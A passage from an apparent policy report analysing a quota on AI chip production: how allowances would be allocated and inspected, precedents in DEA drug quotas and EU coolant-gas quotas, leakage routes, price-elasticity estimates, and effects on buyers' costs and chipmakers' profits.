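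An auction avoids the argument over past shares and gives the quota rent to the public. In Plan A, the proceeds from compute permits pay for a citizens' dividend. However, a dominant designer could keep rivals out of the market by buying more allowances than it needed, so an auction would need a limit on how many one firm could hold.

Trading would let allowances pass to whoever could use them to make the most valuable chips. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, argue for such market-based methods because they think the AI industry's reliance on scale has shut out academics and smaller companies and increased its environmental harm. They want to reward efficiency, which has a drawback for a quota meant to slow AI, because more efficient developers make faster progress with the same chips.

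With either method, the law has to define which company counts as the producer. Google, Broadcom, TSMC and a memory company all help make a TPU. If TSMC held the allowances, it could decide which designers got their chips made. If designers held them instead, no single foundry would make that choice, and TSMC could refuse any order that came without allowances.

The same ambiguity would arise on a larger scale if a treaty divided the quota by country. Dividing it by where chips are made would give Taiwan nearly all of it, while dividing it by where they are designed would favour the United States. The Pause Button proposal names the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as possible members of a "Chip Producers Alliance", and leaves them to settle the shares. China is not on the list. It would probably reject a quota based on its present output, which American export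 controls have held down, and its rivals probably would not offer much more.

Negotiators could make a deal easier to reach by separating the right to make chips from the right to own them. Under Plan A, middle powers receive a share of compute as a condition of joining, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post defending the plan. A country with no chip industry could then benefit from a quota without building factories.

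### Inspection and penalties

Under the Pause Button design, chipmakers would log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger. National regulators and international inspectors would compare the entries with factory output and shipping records, and carry out random inspections. This approach draws on drug regulators' audits of pharmaceutical plants, which cover equipment and paperwork as well as the product. The design also calls for tracking the inputs a secret factory would need, such as lithography machines and the equipment used for HBM production and advanced packaging.

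If inspectors relied on wafer records alone, a foundry could cheat by overstating how many of the processors on each wafer were defective. If it declared that 60% of its processors worked when 70% did, it could hide one chip for every six it reported. But each hidden chip would still need memory from another company and a place in a data centre. An inspector who compared the foundry's figures with the memory makers' sales could find the discrepancy.

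Inspectors could also check the data centres where the chips are used. About 99% of the compute relevant to AI sits in large data centres that companies could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox. They estimate that the hardware needed to verify Plan A would cost less than $10 billion to begin with, and perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. Much of that hardware would monitor how companies use their chips, which a simple production quota doesn't require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit training. That agreement would also rely on tracking AI chips, so the same inspectors could serve both it and a quota.

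For violations, the Pause Button paper lists fines, loss of the production licence, exclusion from public contracts and a ban on buying essential tools and software. It also cites the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the government paid farmers to grow less, as a model for combining penalties with incentives. It doesn't specify how large a fine should be. If an illegal chip brings in $20,000 of profit and inspectors catch one in four, the fine for each chip caught would have to exceed $80,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average.

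Threats of the harshest penalties are also hard to believe. Revoking TSMC's licence, for example, would halt much of the electronics industry. A smaller penalty that regulators would actually use, such as deducting any excess production from the next year's allowance, would probably be a better deterrent.

### The model of medicine quotas

The paper cites the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) as the precedent for its yearly quotas, and mentions the oil-exporting countries' output agreements as another. American law requires the DEA to limit the production of drugs in the two most tightly controlled categories, Schedules I and II, which include many opioids and the amphetamines in Adderall. Each year the agency estimates how much of each drug patients, researchers and exporters will need, adds an amount for stocks and divides the total among manufacturers. Firms that turn the raw drug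 into pills need a separate quota to buy it.

In October 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a shortage of Adderall. The shortage had begun with production delays at Teva, a large manufacturer, while demand was rising. Some critics blamed the quotas. The DEA replied in August 2023, in a joint letter with the FDA, that manufacturers had sold only about 70% of what their quotas allowed and, by its count, could have made about a billion more doses.

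That reply shows that the overall limit isn't to blame, but the way the DEA divides it still could be. One firm can run out of quota while another leaves its share unused, even when the total looks sufficient. The DEA also missed its deadlines for setting quotas in every year from 2001 to 2014, according to a 2015 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Late decisions would be at least as disruptive for chipmakers, who have to order memory and start wafers months before a chip is finished. Tradable allowances would help with the uneven division of quota, because a firm that couldn't use its share could sell it.

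Astral Codex Ten also compares chip regulation with the rules for controlled medicines, and argues that such rules do little to raise prices. A month's supply of the sedative Xanax costs about $14, although its makers and sellers must register and accept inspections. The post's guess is that similar rules would move chipmaking from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden to the 95th. But Xanax is in Schedule IV, which has no production quotas, so its price is evidence that registration and inspection can be cheap but doesn't show how a cap on output would affect prices. The post acknowledges that controlled medicines suffer "occasional crippling shortages".

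A more basic difference is that the DEA tries to set its quotas high enough to cover all legitimate use, whereas a compute quota has to fall short of what buyers want. The medicine system is a useful guide to administering quotas but offers little evidence about quotas meant to leave some demand unmet.

### The European quotas on coolant gases

The European Union's limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are a closer precedent in this respect. HFCs are used in refrigerators and air conditioners, and most are powerful greenhouse gases. Since 2015, companies have needed a quota to put them on the European market. The total shrinks on a published schedule, and fell to 93% of the starting level in 2016, 63% in 2018 and 31% in 2024. Quotas are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which weights each gas by its effect on the climate, much as the H100-equivalent weights chips by speed. Companies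 could therefore sell more coolant under the same quota by switching to gases that cause less warming.

Importers had stocked up in 2014, and the first limits had little effect on prices. Prices jumped as the large cut of 2018 approached. Common coolants rose to several times their 2014 price, and R-404A, which has an especially strong warming effect, rose roughly tenfold. Prices began to fall during 2018, partly because users switched to other gases and partly because of illegal imports.

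The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, used customs data to estimate that illegal imports reached as much as 16.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2018, about 16% of that year's quota. A trade body for the chemical producers estimated that the total could be as high as about a third of the quota. Both organisations wanted stricter enforcement, and black markets can't be measured exactly, but even the lower estimate is a substantial share of the quota.

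The EU gave most of the quota to established companies for free, in proportion to their past sales, and reserved 11% for others. A company that exceeds its quota loses twice the excess from its next allocation. Under revised rules adopted in 2024, companies now pay €3 for each tonne of quota, and newcomers need experience in the trade.

AI chips should be harder to smuggle past a quota than HFCs if the countries that make them take part. The EU limited sales in one region while factories elsewhere, especially in China, kept producing HFCs without limit. A compute quota would apply at the factory, and very few factories would need monitoring. If only the countries that buy chips adopted a quota, they would face much the same smuggling problem as the EU.

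### Foreign production and other leaks

China is the most important producer that might not join a quota. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there, including chips that China makes itself, compared with 72% in the United States. China's share of production is smaller and less certain. Huawei accounted for about 6% in 2025, and other Chinese firms added to that. Estimates of Huawei's output that year by the research firm SemiAnalysis and by Bloomberg differ by 50%, which suggests that a Chinese quota would be hard to verify from outside the country.

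Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. China intends to close this gap. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, reports that the government wants 80% of the chips in the planned national network to be Chinese, although limited domestic production could delay its 2028 timetable.

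In the running example, suppose the quota covers 94 of the 100 units of output, and the other six come from outside producers who double their output every year. After four years the world's stock is 723 instead of 567, and the quota's delay is 2.4 years instead of 2.7. That loss of time is modest, but in the fourth year the outside producers make 96 units, more than all the producers under the quota combined. Governments that had accepted the limit would be under great pressure to abandon it well before then. They could slow the outside producers' growth by refusing to sell chipmaking equipment and memory to countries that stayed out.

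Buying ahead of the start date is a smaller problem for AI chips than it was for HFCs, because chip factories are already working close to capacity. Companies could still stockpile memory and unpackaged processors, and ordinary growth in production would weaken the quota even if they didn't. In the example, a year's notice would let manufacturers add 250 units before the freeze began, as much as the quota would allow in two and a half years. Regulators could limit this by counting everything made after the announcement against later allowances.

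Smuggling a chip to another country after the factory has reported it changes who has the compute but not how much exists, because the chip has already used up part of the quota. American regulators already struggle with this kind of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that cites the risk in requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Smuggling is more serious for a production quota when it involves chips that a factory never reported, or equipment and memory that let producers outside the quota expand.

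Consumer hardware is the remaining loophole. Astral Codex Ten plays down the danger, noting that an H100 costs about $40,000 and that many small chips are a poor substitute because they have slow connections and limited memory. The largest successful training run on scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models, and it used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could assemble in secret.

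That argument is convincing for phones and laptops but less so for the best gaming cards and desktop AI machines. Some of these come within a factor of three of data-centre chips on most measures and cost far less than $40,000. If a quota drove up the price of AI chips, more buyers would turn to this consumer hardware, particularly for running models that fit on one or a few cards. Training across slow connections is also getting easier. The Pause Button paper cites Google DeepMind work that cut the necessary bandwidth a hundredfold with similar results. A quota would therefore have to cover the most powerful consumer cards from the start, or require manufacturers to make them unsuitable for AI work.

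Under Plan A, governments wouldn't restrict the rest of the consumer market unless output seemed on course to reach about twice its current level. They could then introduce tradable limits on consumer hardware, require new designs that can't train AI, or do both by limiting only the chips that manufacturers hadn't redesigned. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, though some laptops might cost more. At current growth rates, output would roughly double by the mid-2030s, but a binding quota on AI chips could bring the date forward by leading AI companies to buy consumer hardware.

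## What a quota does to chip prices and who pays

The more a quota raised the price of AI chips, the more buyers would turn to consumer hardware. The price rises because producers have fewer chips to sell while buyers want as many as before. Buyers bid the price up until enough of them drop out or buy fewer chips to bring total purchases down to the quota.

How high the bidding goes depends on how easily buyers give up. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one per cent. If e is the same at every price,

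new price / old price = (new quantity / old quantity)^(−1/e)

Suppose a quota halves output. If the price elasticity of demand, e, is 0.5, the price has to quadruple, because buyers are reluctant to cut back. If e is 1, the price doubles. If e is 2, the price rises to only 1.41 times its old level, because many buyers leave as soon as chips cost more.

Under a freeze, the old quantity in the formula is whatever manufacturers would have made without the quota. In the running example, they would have made 250 units in the first year instead of 100, so with e at 1 the price would be 2.5 times the price without the quota. By the fourth year it would be 39 times as high. With e at 0.5, the fourth-year price would be about 1,500 times as high, which nobody would pay. Elasticity would almost certainly rise long before prices reached that level, so the formula is a reasonable guide only for the first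 year or two of a freeze.

### How sensitive buyers are to price

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the elasticity of demand for AI chips or rented compute. The nearest measurement is for tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies count to price the use of their models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Several suppliers there often run the same open model at different prices, so the researchers could measure how a supplier's daily sales changed when its price moved relative to its competitors'. A 1% higher relative price was associated with about 1.1% fewer tokens sold.

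That figure probably overstates how buyers would respond to a quota. A developer can avoid one supplier's price rise by getting the same model from another, but a quota would raise costs for all suppliers at once. Demirer and colleagues say the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller, though they don't estimate it. Some of the measured response also came from OpenRouter's software, which picks a supplier partly on price when the customer leaves the choice open. But the data capture reactions over days, and companies take much longer to decide how far to rely on AI, so the response over several years could be larger.

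Estimating demand for chips from demand for tokens adds more uncertainty. Chips are only part of the cost of a token, along with electricity, buildings and the developer's profit. If chips made up half of it, doubling their price would raise the price of a token by 50%, and demand would fall less than if token prices had doubled. But companies can also get more tokens out of each chip with smaller models and better software, which makes demand for chips more elastic. Token prices and GPU rents also moved in opposite directions during 2026, according to Phillips (2026), *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*.

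*State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, draws on broader trends and calls overall demand inelastic, partly because customers make heavy use of expensive models. But those models are also better, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. When Demirer and colleagues ignored differences between models, they estimated a price elasticity of 0.55, half their preferred figure.

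*The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the research firm SemiAnalysis, also describes demand as fairly inelastic for now. The firm reasons that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so GPU rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. This is the firm's own judgement, and part of its business is helping AI labs find GPUs to rent.

*Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026), written for the trading firm Citadel Securities, argues the opposite. The average price customers paid for tokens fell 40% between the end of June and mid-August 2026. In July alone, AI spending per employee rose 49% among the 1% of firms that spent the most per employee, and 9% at the median firm. If spending rises when the price falls, e is greater than 1. Flight admits that the data are poor, and the inference has two other problems. Spending on AI was already growing very fast, so much of July's increase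 might have happened at the old prices. The average price also falls whenever customers switch to cheaper models, even if no seller has cut its price.

On this evidence, e is probably below 1 over a few months and could be above 1 over several years. It may also change as the market matures. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) ranks buyers by price sensitivity, from independent developers (very sensitive) to users of robots and medical systems (hardly sensitive). It predicts that as robotic and medical use grows, overall elasticity will fall and any cut in supply will raise prices more, as in electricity markets. The argument is plausible, but the ranking is based on reasoning, not measured demand.

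### What buyers lose and where it goes

Suppose e is 1 and each unit of compute costs 1 to make and sells for 1. If a quota cuts output from 100 units to 50, the price rises to 2. Buyers lose about 69 in total (100 × ln 2, the area to the left of the demand curve between the two prices).

Of that, 50 is what buyers pay in higher prices for the 50 units they still get. This is the quota rent, which goes to the public if the government auctions production allowances and to the firms if it gives them away.

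The remaining 19 is lost to buyers and goes to no one else. These buyers would have paid more than a chip costs to make but less than 2, and now go without.

| Elasticity | New price | Buyers' loss | Passes to holders of the quota rent | Lost outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 69.3 | 50 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 29.3 | 20.7 | 8.6 |

In all three cases, more than 70% of what buyers lose goes to someone else. The choice between auctioning allowances and giving them away affects who gets this money, which is more than the outright loss. The last column shows the cost of the quota before counting any benefit from slower AI.

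These figures cover only newly made chips. Many customers rent compute from a cloud company, and a quota would raise the rent on chips already in service as well as on new ones. The extra rent on older chips would go to the owners of existing data centres, and an auction of production allowances would not recover any of it. SemiAnalysis expected a similar effect from the 2026 shortage and named cloud companies with many H100s and short contracts among the clearest winners.

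Higher rents also encourage owners to keep old chips running. A quota would therefore slow retirements, and the installed stock would grow for longer than if owners replaced chips on their usual schedule.

### Prices and rationing in the 2025–26 shortage

The chip shortage of 2025–26 is the best available evidence of how prices respond when output can't keep up with demand. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how chip production replaced electricity as the tightest limit on new data centres. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive said demand for its most advanced production was about three times what the company could supply. Manufacturers had not built enough factories in time.

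The effect was to reverse a long decline in rents. SemiAnalysis found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Analysts had expected the H100 to become much cheaper as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year contracts at $2.10–2.70 in April 2026, slightly above the $2.20–2.50 of mid-2024 but below the $2.70–3.40 of early 2023. CNAS's claim that the H100 cost more to rent in spring 2026 than several years earlier is therefore true only of some earlier dates.

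Chips were also scarcer than rents suggest. SemiAnalysis's broader index of H100 rents stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 an hour from July 2025 to March 2026, even though there were no H100s left to rent on demand from February. Cloud companies usually fix their on-demand prices and change them only occasionally, so when demand jumps, chips sell out before prices rise. When SemiAnalysis asked suppliers for as few as 64 older GPUs, half had sold out. Some customers paid Amazon $14 an hour for each newer B200, and others sublet part of their own clusters.

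H100 rents then fell 41% from a peak in May to a low in June and rose 20% by August, according to a price series from the prediction market Kalshi that Flight cites. In another series, from the compute-trading platform Ornn, they rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, for the Korean news site iNews24, that companies that couldn't get newer chips were turning to the four-year-old H100. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia models by 17–21% from October, according to Scott (2026) in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

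By the end of November the market had turned again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a surplus that had appeared within a few weeks. A few days later, in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers described start-ups quietly trying to pass on capacity they had committed to rent. It is too early to tell whether the shortage is ending. In the summer, according to remarks quoted by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, Amazon's chief executive expected it to last through 2027.

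Swings of this size are normal when supply can't respond quickly, because every change in demand then changes the price. A quota would let producers cut output in a slump but not raise it above the limit in a boom. Fear of scarcity can raise price peaks further, because buyers who expect prices to rise order early. SemiAnalysis saw cloud companies doing this in spring 2026.

Memory prices rose far more than GPU rents. Some types of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, went up by more than 600% during 2025, CNAS reports, and flash storage by more than 300%. Analysts expected this to shrink the personal computer market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. If a sevenfold price rise reduced purchases by only 13%, the elasticity would be less than 0.1. The true figure is probably higher, because the steepest increases affected only some types of memory and manufacturers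 can put less memory in each device. Still, a component's price can rise a great deal without reducing sales much when it is a small part of the final product's cost.

AI companies also rationed their customers' use of compute. Anthropic, for example, tightened its limits on the use of Claude at peak hours. According to CNAS, a company short of compute can also raise prices, spend less on research, train smaller models or offer a worse service. Further up the supply chain, offering more money often didn't secure more capacity. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, while reserving some for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. Long-term contracts committed much of the rest. A quota would probably lead to similar rationing, with chips going to the customers suppliers most want to keep.

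China offers some evidence of how a legal limit on supply affects prices. Black-market prices there for Nvidia chips barred by American rules more than doubled, according to Financial Times reporting cited in IntuitionLabs' guide to GPU prices. The legal limit may account for only part of the increase, because prices were rising worldwide at the time and smugglers also charge for the risk they take.

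### How a quota would differ from the shortage

Rents rose throughout the shortage even though output kept growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. A freeze would stop that growth, so after a year or more it would probably raise prices much more than the shortage did.

A quota could have the opposite effect on other electronics. During the shortage, AI chips and consumer devices competed for the same wafers and memory, and AI companies outbid the device makers. People who bought phones and laptops therefore paid part of the cost of the AI boom. A quota on AI chips alone would stop AI companies from taking a growing share of these inputs. A quota that cut output instead of freezing it would also free some of the wafers and memory they use now.

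The relief would be greater for memory than for processors. Halving the output of AI chips would free only about 6% of the world's advanced logic capacity for other products. But AI accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, and CNAS estimates that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. The wafers used for the 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in an H100 could instead supply 240–320 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 15 to 20 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

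How much of this relief reached consumers would depend on how regulators wrote the quota. If they counted only high-bandwidth memory, chip designers could switch to ordinary memory and compete with phone makers for it. If buyers turned to gaming cards and desktop AI machines, making those would use up some of the freed wafers and memory. The relief would also fade if memory companies responded to the quota by building fewer factories.

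### Who could still afford compute

Some buyers are much more sensitive to price than others, which the formula does not account for. Suppose two groups each buy 50 units at a price of 1. Large AI developers and companies that depend on AI have an elasticity of 0.5, while universities, small start-ups and hobbyists have an elasticity of 2. If a quota halves total output, the price rises to about 1.9. The first group then buys 36 units, 28% fewer than before, and the second buys 14, 72% fewer.

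A low elasticity doesn't mean a buyer makes better use of chips. A university with a fixed grant can buy only half as many when the price doubles, however valuable its research is.

The largest buyers have plenty of money. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it in AI infrastructure. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April. The National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing, has far less. Congress approved $30 million to keep it running through the 2026 fiscal year, and CNAS calculates that private companies were investing about $23,000 in AI for every dollar of that funding. The $30 million would have rented about 2,000 H100s for a year at the contract price of October 2025, but fewer than 1,500 at the March 2026 price.

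CNAS wants Congress to increase this funding. Under a quota, the subsidy couldn't add to the number of chips, so each chip a university rented would be one fewer for someone else, and the extra bidding would push the price up slightly. The subsidy may still be worthwhile, and an auction of production allowances would raise money to pay for it.

Start-ups may also be unable to get the chips they need even when they have the money, because suppliers in a tight market can choose their customers. Large AI labs sign contracts for four or five years, often for tens of thousands of GPUs. According to SemiAnalysis, they also renewed contracts on older chips, which kept those chips off the market. Smaller companies mostly rent for one to three years. In 2026 they faced higher prices and demands for larger advance payments, and some of the biggest specialised cloud companies refused to rent out single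 servers.

Poorer countries start with a very small share of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that all countries other than the United States and China have together received only about 18% of the AI compute sold since 2022, and that figure includes rich countries such as Japan and most of Europe. A quota would favour countries that had already bought their chips and make it harder for latecomers to build their own data centres.

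Most people in poorer countries would notice a quota as higher prices for AI services or stricter limits on free use. They could avoid some of this by switching to cheaper models. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores.

Businesses already spend very different amounts on AI. Flight reports that between October 2023 and July 2026, monthly AI spending per employee rose by $6,542 among the top 1% of firms and by less than $10 at the median firm. The median firm would therefore lose little money if compute doubled in price, though it might lose more if high prices discouraged it from adopting AI at all.

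### Whether compute would still get cheaper

Compute gets cheaper every year, so a quota might only slow the fall in prices. Copenhagen Economics (2025) found that the inflation-adjusted price of GPU processing power had been falling in the years before the shortage. An Astral Codex Ten post says computing power gets 30% cheaper each year and argues that this trend would immediately overwhelm any price increase from regulation. But that argument assumes an increase of only a few per cent, which is the post's guess for registration and inspection. A cap on output could raise prices far more.

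The elasticity formula can test whether the reply also holds for a quota. Suppose that without one, output would grow 2.5 times a year while the price fell 30%. If the quota lets output grow by a factor g each year, the price changes every year by a factor of

0.7 × (2.5 / g)^(1/e)

The first part is the trend without a quota, and the second is the extra scarcity that each year adds.

| Output the quota allows | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
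|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power frozen | +338% | +75% | +11% |
| 30% more computing power each year | +159% | +35% | −3% |
| Number of chips frozen (60% more computing power) | +71% | +9% | −13% |
| Twice as much computing power each year | +9% | −13% | −22% |

Under a freeze on computing power, the price keeps falling only if e is above about 2.6, which is higher than any evidence suggests. Under an allowance that doubles every year, compute gets cheaper in most cases, but this quota would delay AI by less than a year. The reply is most convincing for an intermediate quota if buyers are fairly sensitive to price. With e at 2, a quota could let output grow 30% a year and keep the price almost flat while still delaying AI by about two years.

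Under a freeze on computing power, better manufacturing wouldn't lower chip prices. Buyers' bids would set the price, so a fall in production costs would only widen the quota rent, which is the gap between the price and the cost of production.

Scarcity can also push prices up despite the downward trend, as it did in the shortage. In early 2025, a one-year H100 contract cost about $1.95 an hour. A 30% fall would have brought the price down to about $1.37 a year later, but in March 2026 it was $2.35, about 70% higher than $1.37.

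The reply is stronger for people who use AI models than for those who buy chips, because better software also lowers the cost of a given result. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that the price of using AI models, adjusted for quality, falls by about 70% a year. If cheaper chips account for a 30% fall, software and other improvements must account for a further 57% fall. If these improvements continued under a freeze on computing power and e were 1, chip prices would rise 75% a year, but the price of a given AI capability would still fall by about 25%. If e were 0.5, the price of that capability would rise by almost 90%. It would fall more slowly, or rise faster, if scarce compute held back software research.

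Even such a fall in price mainly helps people content with older capabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that prices fall because new models arrive, while the prices of existing models hardly change. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much after two years, yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025 because they kept moving to better models. Under a quota, a student could probably still get last year's AI for less than it cost last year, but anyone who needed this year's AI would be bidding against companies with far more money.

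## When a quota cuts chipmakers' profits and when it raises them

Most of what buyers lose under a quota goes to whoever holds the right to produce. If the government gives that right to chipmakers for free, a quota could raise their profits even though they sell fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues thought this outcome unlikely.

Producers often gain from limits on output (Gellhorn, 1975). Competing firms tend to produce more than would maximize their combined profit, because each one ignores how its extra sales lower the others' prices. A legal limit can prevent this overproduction, which is why producers often ask governments for one.

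Sastry and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a quota on AI chips would raise chipmakers' profits. First, a government would choose the level of output that slows AI by the right amount, which need not be the level that maximises profits. Second, in such a concentrated industry, firms have presumably already used their power over prices to hold output near the most profitable level, so a further cut would probably reduce their profits. The second reason is stronger the more closely the market resembles a monopoly.

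### A worked example

Suppose the price of a chip is 100 minus the number sold, and each chip costs 20 to make. A monopolist, the only seller in the market, would make 40 chips and sell them at 60 each. Its profit would be 40 × 40 = 1,600. Making either 30 or 50 chips would earn it only 1,500.

If many firms compete, they add output until the price falls to cost. Together they make 80 chips, sell them at 20 each, and earn no profit.

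Each of two equal rivals makes the number of chips that earns it the most, given the other's output. They make 26.7 chips each, or 53.3 in total, and together earn 1,422. They could earn 1,600 if each made only 20. But if one did so, the other could make 30 and earn 900, leaving the first with 600. Competition law also generally forbids them to agree on a limit. A quota of 40, split equally, would limit each to 20.

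| Producers | Output without a quota | Joint profit without a quota | Quotas that raise joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 40 | 1,600 | None |
| Two equal rivals | 53.3 | 1,422 | Between 26.7 and 53.3 |
| Three equal rivals | 60 | 1,200 | Between 20 and 60 |
| Many competing firms | 80 | 0 | Any below 80 |

A quota of 40 raises the total profit of the competing firms, and of each set of rivals, to 1,600 and leaves the monopolist's profit unchanged. A quota of 20 raises the price to 80 but leaves the producers with a total profit of only 1,200. That is a gain for the competing firms, which earn nothing without a quota, but the monopolist and the two rivals earn less than they would without one.

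In this example, two equal rivals gain from any quota that cuts output by less than half, and three gain from any cut of less than two thirds. Sastry and colleagues' argument is therefore right for a monopolist, but a quota can still raise profits in a very concentrated market.

### A freeze in a growing market

Because demand for AI chips is growing, even a freeze on output soon amounts to a deep cut. This would happen, for example, if the number of buyers grew 2.5-fold each year, new buyers were willing to pay as much as the old ones, and regulators froze output at its starting level.

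| Producers | Profit before the freeze | Year 1, frozen | Year 1, no quota | Year 2, frozen | Year 2, no quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 1,600 | 2,560 | 4,000 | 2,944 | 10,000 |
| Two equal rivals | 1,422 | 3,129 | 3,556 | 3,812 | 8,889 |
| Three equal rivals | 1,200 | 3,360 | 3,000 | 4,224 | 7,500 |
| Many competing firms | 0 | 3,840 | 0 | 5,376 | 0 |

All the producers earn more under the freeze than they did before it. But the monopolist and the two rivals earn less than they would have without the freeze, and the three rivals do too by the second year. A company could therefore report record profits under a quota and still have good reason to want it removed.

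Chipmakers would do better under a looser quota. If output could double every year, the quota would leave two rivals better off for three years and three rivals better off for four. In the report's running example, though, that quota delays AI by less than a year. If output could grow only 30% a year, which delays AI by about two years, the rivals would gain in the first year and lose from the second, whether there were two or three of them. So if only a few firms make AI chips, the quotas they would welcome are mostly too loose or too brief to slow AI much.

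This conclusion depends on how buyers respond to very high prices. In the example, they become more sensitive to price as it rises, and nobody pays more than 100. If the price elasticity of demand, e, stayed below 1 at every price, each further cut in production would raise revenue, and producers would gain however tight the quota was. Revenue can't keep rising indefinitely, because buyers would run out of money, but it could rise throughout a moderate cut.

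### What chipmakers earn now

In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had sales of $115.8 billion and a gross margin (the share of sales left after the direct cost of its products) of 74.8%. TSMC's gross margin in the third quarter was 66.4% (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). The memory maker SK Hynix was the most profitable of the three relative to its sales. Its operating margin, which also subtracts research and overheads, reached 80% (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

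| Company | Quarterly sales | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| SK Hynix | about $79 billion | $62.8 billion | 80% |
| TSMC | $46.7 billion | about $27 billion | 59% |

Nvidia's margin is a rough guide to how much it could gain from a quota. A monopolist earns the most when its margin over cost, as a share of the price, equals 1/e, where e is the price elasticity of demand. A margin of 75% therefore corresponds to an e of about 1.3. If buyers were less sensitive to price than that, a monopolist could earn more by selling fewer chips at a higher price.

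Nvidia can't safely do this alone, because some customers would switch to AMD's chips or Google's TPUs. A quota covering every chip designer would largely remove that option. The quota's effect therefore depends on how sensitive buyers are to the price of AI chips in general, and they are probably less sensitive to that than to the price of Nvidia's chips alone.

The next table shows how Nvidia's gross profit, about $87 billion in its latest quarter, would change if a quota halved its output. It assumes that Nvidia receives its allowances free, that its suppliers' prices don't change and that all its sales are AI chips, although data-centre products make up 93% of its sales.

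| Elasticity of demand for AI chips | Quarterly gross profit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $217 billion | +151% |
| 1 | $101 billion | +17% |
| 1.5 | $77 billion | −11% |
| 2 | $67 billion | −22% |

Nvidia breaks even when e is about 1.24. Since e is probably lower over a few months than over several years, Nvidia might gain from a quota at first and lose later. This result is less clear-cut than Sastry and colleagues' prediction.

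A sudden quota would also leave Nvidia paying for components and factory capacity that it couldn't use, unless its contracts allowed it to cancel. These figures leave out that cost. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The new total is more than three years of production spending at Nvidia's latest rate.

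Unlike Nvidia, Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres, so a higher chip price brings them no income on the chips they keep, although they can charge their cloud customers more. Google is also becoming a seller. Epoch AI notes that outside customers such as Anthropic began buying TPUs in 2026. If regulators divided a quota according to past output, Google's fast-growing chip business could no longer gain ground on Nvidia. That protection could be worth a good deal to Nvidia, even if the quota lowered the industry's total profit.

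### Suppliers and the memory slump of 2023

Foundries and memory makers could lose from a quota even if the designers gained. Under a limit on finished chips, designers need fewer processors and memory stacks, and the higher price of the finished chip goes to the designers first. Suppose 10 of the 20 that each chip costs in the worked example is profit for suppliers. When a quota cuts the output of two rival designers from 53.3 to 40, the designers gain 178 and the suppliers lose 133, so the supply chain as a whole gains only about 44.

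Designers would also find it easier to bargain with TSMC. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, describes TSMC as increasingly open about the bargaining power it gets from its technology and scale. That power is greatest when customers compete for its production lines. If designers held all the allowances and could use only part of TSMC's packaging capacity, TSMC would have to compete for their orders. It could sell its spare advanced wafers to phone makers, but it has few other customers for the packaging.

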